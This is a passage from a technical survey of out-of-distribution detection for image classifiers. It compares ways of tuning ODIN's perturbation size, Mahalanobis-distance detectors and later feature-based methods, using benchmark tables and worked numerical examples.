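| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 0–0.0010 | 0.0002–0.0004 | 0.0014–0.0038 |

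Removing a fifth of the classes and retraining cut the best ε roughly tenfold on the 28-layer Wide ResNet but hardly changed it on the DenseNet. For the cropped LSUN scenes, the best ε was 0 with CIFAR-10 as training data, but with CIFAR-100 it was 0.0038 on all three networks, almost the largest value in the grid. A published ε is therefore a poor guide for a new network, even one with the same architecture.

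Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of OOD set for tuning appears to be unimportant, and that is fair for most of their CIFAR-10 tests. The exception is cropped LSUN. On the DenseNet, its FPR95 was 8.1% with settings tuned on cropped LSUN itself and 13.8% with settings tuned on any other set. On the 28-layer Wide ResNet, it rose from 21.8% to between 28.1% and 31.3%.

Tuning on random noise is an easy alternative that appears in the paper's tables but gets little discussion. Anyone can generate noise, so this requires no guess about what the detector will meet. On the DenseNet, tuning on Gaussian noise gave the same settings as tuning on most of the photograph sets. On the 28-layer Wide ResNet, the settings chosen on noise raised FPR95 by 1.5 to 3.1 points on four of the photograph sets and by 7.9 points on cropped LSUN. These tests cover only CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet trained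 on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1 on noise but 1000 on all the photograph sets, so tuning on noise might work much less well there.

Other researchers have questioned whether it is fair to tune on the test distribution. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little compared 15 detectors in 2019 under what they called a less biased evaluation. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) report in *Generalized ODIN* that ODIN outperformed several popular alternatives in that comparison, but that the comparison also raised the concern that settings tuned on one OOD set might fail on another. Jevnisek and Avidan cite the same study more harshly, as evidence that relying on OOD samples gives low accuracy on realistic high-dimensional images.

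### Searching with in-distribution images only

Hsu and colleagues proposed a rule that needs no OOD images. It takes the ε that gives the highest total score on a set of in-distribution validation images after the step:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} S(\tilde{x})$$

They try six values of ε (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08) and use the same chosen value against every OOD set. The rule doesn't need class labels either. Because neighbouring values differ by a factor of two, the best one in the grid may overshoot the true maximum, so they suggest halving it. They found that halving improved or maintained performance with every score they tried.

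They argue that in-distribution scores rise more than OOD scores, so an ε that raises the in-distribution scores a lot should be enough to separate the two groups. But the formula contains no OOD scores, and the ε with the highest in-distribution average may not give the widest gap. At $\varepsilon^*$ the in-distribution average has stopped rising. If the OOD scores are still rising there, as in the two-image example, the gap is already shrinking and a smaller step would have been better. This is another reason to halve $\varepsilon^*$, besides the coarse grid. If the OOD scores peak earlier, though, halving moves ε in the wrong direction.

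The rule also can't return zero, because a small enough step raises the score of any image whose gradient isn't zero, and so raises the average. It therefore selects a nonzero step even where the step harms detection, as it does for Liang's DenseNet with cropped LSUN scenes.

Hsu and colleagues write that ODIN tuned this way, with the temperature fixed at 1000, is significantly better than the softmax baseline. Their CIFAR-100 results support this, with a higher AUROC on all eight OOD sets for both listed networks. Their CIFAR-10 results do not show the same consistent advantage. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over three training runs. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

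| OOD images | DenseNet, softmax | DenseNet, ODIN | ResNet-34, softmax | ResNet-34, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 92.1 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 81.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 91.5 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 81.1 |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 77.9 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 93.9 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| iSUN | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| SVHN | 88.1 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 63.9 |
| Uniform noise | 95.4 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 93.3 |
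| Gaussian noise | 94.0 | 98.6 | 89.9 | 97.1 |

ODIN scores below the baseline on five of the eight sets with the DenseNet and on six with the ResNet, where it beats the baseline only on noise. On SVHN, it scores almost 24 points below the baseline with the ResNet. ODIN does better on TNR95, falling below the baseline on only one set with the DenseNet and three with the ResNet. But on four of the photograph sets, the DenseNet's TNR95 had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over the three runs, so retraining the same network with the same data could easily turn a gain into a loss. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of ε, because ODIN and the baseline use different temperatures.

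### The split confidence score

The strongest detector in *Generalized ODIN* doesn't use the softmax score at all. Hsu and colleagues start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume the input is in-distribution. Writing $d_{\text{in}}$ for that assumption, the rule of conditional probability gives

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

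For an unfamiliar image, the numerator might be 0.09 and the denominator 0.1. Both are low, as they should be, but their ratio is 0.9, which indicates high confidence.

To keep the two parts separate, they replace the network's usual output with two and compute each logit as a quotient, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$. The numerator $h_i$ measures how well the image's features match class $i$, for instance by the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for that class. The denominator $g$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that acts as a temperature for that image. Training uses the ordinary classification loss and no OOD images. At test time the detector scores an image by its largest $h_i$ or by $g$.

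Nothing in the training forces $h$ and $g$ to behave like the two probabilities, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, but the cosine version works well. Their tables list it with and without input preprocessing, which isolates the effect of the ε rule. Averaged over the eight OOD sets on the ResNet-34, the AUROCs are:

| Training data | Softmax score | Cosine score, no step | Cosine score with step |
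|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.5% | 94.2% | 96.2% |

The new score accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The step adds two points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10. However, the user has to train a new network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.5% to 75.8%.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins

Another way to choose the perturbation size without OOD images is to use adversarial images instead. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) attacked in-distribution images with FGSM, a one-step attack, and chose the settings that best separated the originals from the attacked copies. The method assumes that settings that work on FGSM images will also work on OOD images.

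They applied it to ODIN and to their own Mahalanobis detector, which scores an image by its distance from the nearest class in the network's features and uses a step of the same kind. For both, they searched eleven values of ε from 0 to 0.2. They then compared the results with those from tuning on 1,000 images from each in-distribution and OOD set. The table gives TNR95 in per cent for a ResNet with 34 layers:

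| Training data | OOD images | Softmax | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, FGSM tuning | Mahalanobis, OOD tuning | Mahalanobis, FGSM tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
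| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, FGSM images substitute well for Tiny ImageNet and LSUN but poorly for SVHN, where ODIN loses 46 points. For the CIFAR-100 network, they substitute poorly for all three datasets. On SVHN, ODIN reaches only 12.2%, while the softmax score reaches 20.3% without any tuning.

Lee and colleagues say that their Mahalanobis detector keeps its performance when they tune it without OOD data. That holds for their DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the detector lost at most 1.2 points, but not for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where it lost between 20 and 50 points. It still beat ODIN in every row of the results table.

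The search that set ε also set ODIN's temperature and the weights that the Mahalanobis detector gives to the network's layers, so these losses don't come from ε alone. Still, both columns for each detector come from the same ResNet, so the comparison does measure how much worse each detector does without the OOD images.

A similar comparison in *Generalized ODIN* is harder to interpret. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues list a TNR95 of 92.4% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet for ODIN with OOD tuning and 51.9% with their own rule, which uses no OOD data. They copied the first figure from Lee and colleagues, who had trained a different copy of the network. Even the plain softmax score was 58.9% on one copy and 47.4% on the other. On CIFAR-100, OOD tuning did worse than the rule, at 42.6% against 59.4%. Differences between the networks probably explain much of both results.

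One likely reason FGSM images fail as stand-ins for OOD images is that they still show familiar objects, covered with a fine pattern computed from the network's gradient. An OOD image, such as a house number shown to a network trained on other objects, is a clean picture of something unfamiliar. The network's gradients may behave quite differently in the two cases, so the settings that work best on one may be a poor guide to the other. For a DenseNet trained on SVHN, ODIN tuned on FGSM images had exactly the same TNR95 as the softmax score on all three OOD sets, as would happen if the search had chosen a temperature of 1 and a step size of zero.

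### Changing the network to suit the step

*Learning ODIN*, by Jevnisek and Avidan, fixes ε in advance and trains the network, with an extra loss term, so that a step of that size works better. Despite the title, the method does not learn ε but uses values chosen in earlier work, 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for CIFAR-100.

The extra loss has its own weight, λ, but this doesn't seem to need careful tuning. Across six values of λ from 0.000001 to 0.1, AUROC varied by less than half a point and FPR95 by about 2.5 points, while classification accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. For larger images, a network already trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. The method requires control over training, so it doesn't help with a classifier that can't be changed.

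### Taking a smaller step, or none

The simplest choice is ε = 0, which leaves the input unchanged. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* uses this setting for ODIN on ImageNet. Compared with the softmax score, temperature scaling alone lowered FPR95, averaged over four OOD sets, from 77.0% to 73.0% on a 101-layer ResNet and from 64.5% to 53.2% on a 121-layer DenseNet. The energy score did slightly better, at 71.0% and 51.3%. Liang and colleagues had already chosen ε = 0 for handwritten digits.

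*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) reports that the OpenOOD benchmark searches only two step sizes for ODIN, 0.0014 and 0.0028. Even the smaller one is larger than any step that Liang and colleagues chose for photographs on their Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD's results may therefore understate ODIN's performance on networks that need a smaller step.

Regmi's proposal, invariant ODIN (I-ODIN), reduces the step by changing only part of the image. The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of which part changes. In the main text, I-ODIN changes one colour channel instead of all three, while in the appendix, a mask limits the step to the pixel values with the largest gradients. Either way, the total change is smaller than ODIN's at the same ε.

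Regmi compared the two in OpenOOD's set-up. The table gives AUROC in per cent and adds OpenOOD's figures for the softmax baseline:

| Training data | OOD group | Softmax | ODIN | I-ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
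| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 89.6 |

I-ODIN beats ODIN in every row, which Regmi calls clear superiority. But on CIFAR-10, where the difference is largest, I-ODIN only roughly matches the softmax baseline. Its advantage over ODIN there may come simply from perturbing the image less, and ordinary ODIN might have done as well if the search had included smaller values of ε.

Two of Regmi's other tests isolate the effect of the step because their classifiers have only two classes. That leaves only one logit gap, so temperature can't change the order of the scores, and any difference in ranking between ODIN and the softmax score must come from the step.

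- Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and the OOD images are landscapes with no bird in them. ODIN's AUROC was 84.9%, against 77.2% for the softmax score.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into grey hair and other hair, and the OOD images show bald men. ODIN's AUROC was 71.2%, against 82.5% for the softmax score.

The step raised AUROC by almost 8 points in one test and lowered it by 11 in the other. Even the gain is doubtful, because ODIN's FPR95 on the landscapes was 100%, compared with 60.4% for the softmax score. Under OpenOOD's convention, which Regmi follows, this means a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the landscapes also rejected every bird. I-ODIN stayed within 0.1 points of the softmax AUROC in both tests, so its step had almost no effect.

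### A worked search

Suppose a user has a classifier with the temperature fixed at 1000 and wants to choose among five values of ε. The user has held back five in-distribution images from training and collected five images of house numbers as examples to reject. After deployment, the detector will also receive images of scenes, which the user hasn't anticipated. The scores below are logit margins invented for this example.

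| ε | In-distribution | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0, 11.0, 10.0, 9.0, 7.0 | 10.0, 8.7, 8.0, 7.5, 6.0 | 8.0, 6.5, 6.0, 5.0, 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 14.5, 12.8, 11.8, 10.6, 9.1 | 10.8, 9.7, 8.6, 8.3, 6.5 | 10.3, 8.8, 8.3, 7.3, 6.3 |
| 0.002 | 15.6, 14.2, 13.2, 11.8, 10.6 | 11.4, 10.5, 9.1, 8.9, 6.9 | 12.4, 10.9, 10.4, 9.4, 8.4 |
| 0.004 | 17.0, 15.8, 14.8, 13.0, 11.8 | 12.4, 11.9, 10.1, 9.9, 7.7 | 16.0, 14.5, 14.0, 13.0, 12.0 |
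| 0.008 | 16.2, 14.2, 13.2, 10.6, 7.0 | 13.2, 13.5, 11.5, 10.7, 8.7 | 20.8, 19.3, 18.8, 17.8, 16.8 |

As in the earlier ten-image example, the threshold in each row is the lowest in-distribution score. At ε = 0.002 it is 10.6. One house number scores higher, at 11.4, so FPR95 is 20%. The same calculation for every row gives:

| ε | Average in-distribution score | FPR95, house numbers | FPR95, scenes |
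|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 11.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.002 | 13.1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.004 | 14.5 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.008 | 12.2 | 100% | 100% |

Liang and colleagues would choose the size by searching on the house numbers, which gives 0.002. Hsu and colleagues would choose it without the house numbers, by taking the size that gives the highest average in-distribution score, which is 0.004. Halving that also gives 0.002, but the match is a coincidence. At 0.004, the detector would accept twice as many house numbers as at 0.002, and all of the scenes.

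For the scenes, even 0.002 is too large. Their gradients are larger than those of the in-distribution images, so the step raises their scores more, and FPR95 doubles from 20% to 40%. The results on the house numbers don't show this problem. If the user had also collected a few scenes and averaged the two FPR95 columns, 0.001 and 0.002 would have tied at 30%, and the worst-case FPR95 would have been 40% for both.

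A real search needs far more images but still takes little compute. The direction of the step depends on the image and the temperature but not on ε, so one backward pass per image is enough for the whole grid. Trying 21 values on 2,000 images at one temperature takes 2,000 backward passes and about 42,000 forward passes, or well under a minute at 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass. With a search this short, there is no reason to leave zero out of the grid or to keep an old ε after retraining the network.

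## Using feature distances instead of class probabilities

In most image classifiers, the layer before the logits (the penultimate layer) turns each image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Reducing 512 features to ten logits discards much of the information in the features about the image. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues scores the features directly. Like ODIN, it makes a small change to the input, but the change reduces a distance instead of raising a probability.

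### From training features to a distance

Setting up the detector takes one pass through the labelled training images. Write $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ training images, the detector averages the features:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} f(x_i)$$

It then pools the deviations from these averages, over all $N$ images, into one covariance matrix that all classes share:

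$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \big(f(x_i) - \mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i) - \mu_c\big)^\top$$

The score of a new image is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = -\min_c \big(f(x) - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each deviation by the variance in its direction, so a deviation of a given size counts more in directions where training images of the same class differ less.

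Suppose a network has only two features. Four training cats have features (0, 2), (8, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3), and four dogs have (0, 8), (8, 8), (4, 7) and (4, 9). The class means are (4, 2) and (4, 8). Within classes, the first feature has a variance of 8, the second has a variance of 0.5, and the two don't vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the first deviation squared over 8, plus the second deviation squared over 0.5. For two new images:

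| Image | Euclidean, to cats | Euclidean, to dogs | Squared Mahalanobis, to cats | Squared Mahalanobis, to dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (9, 2) | 5.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 75.1 |
| B, at (4, 4.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |

Euclidean distance makes B look more familiar than A, and Mahalanobis distance does the reverse. The Mahalanobis result is more sensible because A's first feature is 9, close to the cats' range of 0 to 8, whereas B's second feature is between 3 and 7, where no training image falls.

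Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance with a result from statistics. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. This doesn't prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, because other distributions can give the same probabilities. But expanding the distance does show what the softmax score leaves out:

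$$-\big(f - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f - \mu_c\big) = 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c - f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$$

The first two terms are linear in the features, like a logit. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. An image far from all the classes can therefore have a large last term but ordinary differences between its logits, as the truck did in the earlier three-class example.

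### Adding the step and more layers

For the step, the detector finds the nearest class $\hat{c}$ and computes the gradient of the squared distance to it with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that shortens the distance:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \big(f(x) - \mu_{\hat{c}}\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \mu_{\hat{c}}\big)\Big)$$

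The changed image goes through the network again, and the detector takes its distance to whichever class is now nearest.

Lee and colleagues also compute the score at several depths in the network. At the end of each block of layers, the network outputs a stack of small two-dimensional maps, and averaging each map to one number keeps the covariance matrix manageable. Each depth $\ell$ has its own class means, covariance matrix and step, and so its own score $M_\ell$. The final score is a weighted sum:

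$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a two-way classifier, sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$ from examples of images to accept and to reject. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often separated Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images from CIFAR-10 images better than the last layer did.

The full detector takes a lot of compute because it runs a separate step for each depth. With five depths, it runs five backward passes and five more forward passes per image, though those for the early layers can stop partway through the network.

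On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with OOD images for tuning, the detector's lead over ODIN was smaller than on the ResNet discussed earlier. Its TNR95 was 90.8% against ODIN's 86.2% on SVHN, and 97.2% against 96.2% on LSUN. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector's TNR95 was 82.5% against ODIN's 70.6% on SVHN, and 91.4% against 41.2% on LSUN.

### How far the two additions overlap

Lee and colleagues also tested each addition separately, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data:

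| Detector | TNR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, no step | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, with step | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, no step | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, with step | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The distance alone beats the softmax score by 22 points but trails ODIN by 32. With either addition, it overtakes ODIN.

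The step alone adds about 38 points and the extra layers alone add about 37, but the two together add only 42. Either one therefore provides most of the gain, and adding the other contributes 4 or 5 more points.

The preprocessing step and the extra layers catch more of the same SVHN images than chance would predict. Some overlap is inevitable, since the plain distance misses only 45.5% of the images and neither addition can catch more than that. Alone, the step leaves 17% of those misses and the extra layers leave 19%. If they caught images independently, both together would leave about 3% of the misses, or 1.5% of all SVHN images, but they actually leave 3.6% of all images. Even so, adding the step to the multi-layer detector cuts its miss rate by more than half, from 8.5% to 3.6%.

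These results come from one network and one pair of data sets, and the comparison isn't quite even. Both additions have settings that Lee and colleagues chose with the help of SVHN images, while the plain distance has none to tune. Part of the jump from 54.5% to over 90% may therefore come from using examples of the images the detector had to reject.

### Why the step helps here

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that Lee and colleagues' step works for almost the opposite reason to ODIN's, although Lee and colleagues describe the two steps as similar.

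They first questioned the distance's use of one covariance for all classes, which seemed implausible to them because a classifier's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 directions was 20.5% accurate.

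The low-variance directions mattered more for detection. With SVHN as the OOD data and the class means subtracted, the distance over those 503 directions had an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for all 512 directions and 88.1% for the nine highest-variance directions. The distance from the overall mean, which ignores classes, also reached 93.9%. Most of the detector's success on this dataset pair therefore seems to come from information that the classifier barely uses.

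Kamoi and Kobayashi then measured how far the step moved each image's final features. In ODIN, the step helps because it raises the scores of in-distribution images more than those of out-of-distribution images. Here, the features of SVHN images moved further than those of CIFAR-10 images, and a small step shortened the SVHN distances more, which should make detection worse.

What rescues the method is that the step can go too far. If the step shifts the features by $\delta$, the new squared distance to the same class is exactly

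$$\big(f - \mu\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f - \mu\big) + 2\big(f - \mu\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta + \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

For a small step, the middle term is negative and the distance falls. The last term is never negative, and it grows with ε² if the features move roughly in proportion to ε, so the distance eventually rises again. This last term tends to be larger for images whose features move more.

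Suppose the squared distance is $400 - 20{,}000\varepsilon + 1{,}000{,}000\varepsilon^2$ for an in-distribution image and $500 - 60{,}000\varepsilon + 10{,}000{,}000\varepsilon^2$ for an OOD image. The results for several values of ε are:

| ε | In-distribution | OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 450 | 69 |
| 0.003 | 349 | 410 | 61 |
| 0.005 | 325 | 450 | 125 |
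| 0.01 | 300 | 900 | 600 |

A step size of up to 0.003 moves the OOD image towards the class and narrows the gap. By 0.005, the step overshoots for the OOD image but not for the other image, and the gap is wider than it was with no step.

Kamoi and Kobayashi saw this pattern on their ResNet. At ε = 0.01, the average distance was still below its starting value for the CIFAR-10 images but far above it for the SVHN images. They link this to an increase in AUROC from 98.4% to 99.1%. The AUROC figures are for the detector that combines several layers, but the distances come from the last layer only, so this may not explain the whole gain.

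The preprocessing step didn't improve detection for every pair of network and OOD set. In some failures, it didn't increase the OOD distances enough. In others, the in-distribution features moved more than the OOD features, which is the situation that favours ODIN.

Reusing ODIN's settings for this detector is therefore risky. Liang and colleagues tried only steps smaller than 0.01. A researcher whose search stops at too small a step might find only values that worsen detection and conclude that the step is useless.

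If the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN rely on different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the logistic regression, tuned everything on SVHN and tested on LSUN. AUROC rose from 86.1% to 98.4% for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but only from 43.4% to 51.9%, about the same as guessing, for the one trained on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector had scored 98.2% with CIFAR-100 and LSUN when it was tuned on LSUN, so weights fitted to one kind of OOD image can fail on another.

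### Detectors that leave the image unchanged

Several later detectors also score the features but skip the step, so they need no backward pass.

The nearest-neighbour detector, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores the features of the training images, scaled to length 1. It scores a new image by the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour. The method does not require the features to follow Gaussian distributions, but it needs much more storage than a Gaussian model. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so storing them for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The thousand class means and shared covariance matrix of a Gaussian model take about 25 megabytes.

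Relative Mahalanobis, from Ren and colleagues in 2021, also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. It subtracts the distance to that overall distribution from the distance to the nearest class:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = M(x) + \big(f(x) - \mu_0\big)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} \big(f(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

Ren and colleagues designed the method for near-OOD images, which may resemble the training set as a whole without fitting any one class. Subtracting the overall distance still seems odd, since Kamoi and Kobayashi found that this distance detects SVHN well by itself. Results in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* partly support the design. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised AUROC by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.0 on Tiny ImageNet, the two near-OOD sets. It made almost no difference on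 SVHN or textures, but it also raised AUROC by 6.6 points on scenes, which count as far-OOD.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, splits the features into a main subspace, where the training data vary most, and a remainder. If $r(x)$ is the length of the remainder, the detector treats $\alpha r(x)$ as the logit of an additional "unknown" class, where the constant α puts it on the same scale as the real logits. The probability of that class is

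$$p_{\text{unknown}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_i e^{z_i(x)}}$$

and a high value means that the image is probably OOD. ViM thus combines the logits with the low-variance directions that did most of the detecting in the 2020 analysis.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), the newest and simplest of the four, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. Müller and Hein found that on many modern networks, the length of the feature vector varies much more than a shared Gaussian would allow. Images with short vectors got small distances even when they were OOD, so the detector accepted those OOD images as in-distribution. On the vision transformer SwinV2-B, this normalization cut FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of photographs checked by hand to contain no ImageNet classes.

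The detectors differ in what they need:

| Detector | Data kept after setup | Extra work per image | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis with step and several layers | Means and a covariance matrix per layer | A backward and a forward pass per layer, plus distances | ε, layer weights |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of the training images | Search through stored features | $k$ |
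| Relative Mahalanobis | Class means, overall mean, two covariance matrices | Distance to every class and to the overall mean | None |
| ViM | Main subspace, α | One projection | Size of the subspace |
| Mahalanobis++ | Class means, one covariance matrix | Distance to every class | None |

Measurements of speed don't all agree. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, on ImageNet-1K, relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours are slow both to set up and to run, while ViM is slow mainly to set up. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that a nearest-neighbour detector on final-layer features was faster and more accurate than the Mahalanobis detector it was compared with. The ranking probably depends on how each group implemented nearest-neighbour search and which version of the Mahalanobis detector it ran.

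On accuracy, the table below gives AUROC in per cent from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which follows the OpenOOD protocol. The figures are averages over six OOD sets, for a ResNet with 18 layers:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 89.8 | 78.6 |
| ODIN | 86.3 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, no step | 87.9 | 65.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.4 | 82.0 |
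| ViM | 91.9 | 79.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 81.7 |

Müller and Hein compared detectors on many more networks, including vision transformers. They count in-distribution images as positive, as Liang and colleagues do. Their average FPR95 figures, in per cent, are:

| Detector | CIFAR-100, 8 networks | ImageNet-1K, 44 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.9 | 48.9 |
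| ViM | 51.3 | 41.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, no step | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 44.1 | 34.9 |

Relative Mahalanobis averaged 41.8% on the ImageNet networks, and 38.9% with the features scaled the same way. Mahalanobis++ did best of all the methods tested on 30 of the 44 networks. It did worse than the unscaled version on three, two of which already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

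The plain distance looks much worse in the first table than in the second, where it clearly beats the softmax score. The choice of network explains at least part of the difference. On Müller and Hein's own 18-layer ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 79.5%, barely better than the softmax score's 80.6%. The large gains over the softmax score came with transformers and other networks pretrained on more data.

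### What became of the step

Recent papers mostly define the Mahalanobis detector without the preprocessing step. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives only the distance to the nearest class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does the same, although it includes the step when describing ODIN. Müller and Hein write that the field has also moved to using the last layer alone. A recent result labelled "Mahalanobis" therefore usually corresponds to the 54.5% row of the 2018 ablation, not the 96.4% row.

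*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) extends Mahalanobis++ by adding the variance of an image's distances to all the classes. An in-distribution image tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, so its variance is usually higher than that of an OOD image, which tends to be fairly far from all of them. Kim and Yoon report better AUROC and FPR95 than earlier Mahalanobis detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

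Later work has kept the use of several layers more than the preprocessing step. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances from several blocks, with no weights to fit, and its covariance matrix needs inverting only once per model. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, object to adding up separate distances because an image might look normal at each layer but combine the layers' features in a way that no training image does. A sum can't detect that. They instead join the scaled features from a few layers into one long vector and compute a single distance, using a covariance matrix that also captures how the layers vary together. The method selects the layers using training data alone, so the only setting to choose is the number of layers.

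These versions need neither a backward pass for every layer nor a sample of OOD images for tuning, the two requirements that made the 2018 detector awkward. Lee and colleagues tested the preprocessing step only on unscaled features, so their ablation can't show whether it would improve Mahalanobis++. Adding it would require choosing ε for a method that currently has no settings, and the 2020 analysis suggests that a poor choice could worsen detection.

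## Setting the threshold and testing on out-of-distribution data

Users can set τ from in-distribution data alone, but those data determine only how many in-distribution inputs the detector rejects. The number of OOD inputs it accepts also depends on which kinds it receives after deployment, and ODIN's results vary greatly across kinds of OOD images.

### Setting τ

The threshold τ is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, as *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes when defining its own detector. To find τ, the user runs the whole detector on in-distribution images held out from training and picks the value with 5% of the scores below it. These images need no labels. Training images would make τ too high because the network has already fitted them and tends to score them higher than new images.

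The threshold τ must come from scores on the preprocessed images, computed with the final temperature and ε. In the earlier worked search, τ was 7.0 without a step and 10.6 with a step of 0.002. A user who added the step but kept τ at 7.0 would accept four of the five house numbers and all five scenes.

The threshold's reliability also depends on the number of validation images. If τ is the 50th lowest of 1,000 validation scores, the detector will reject 5% of new in-distribution images on average, but an unlucky validation sample could easily make the true rate 6%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) addresses this with conformal p-values, which measure how low a new score ranks among the validation scores. The user chooses a maximum rejection rate and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, and the method sets the threshold low enough to meet both.

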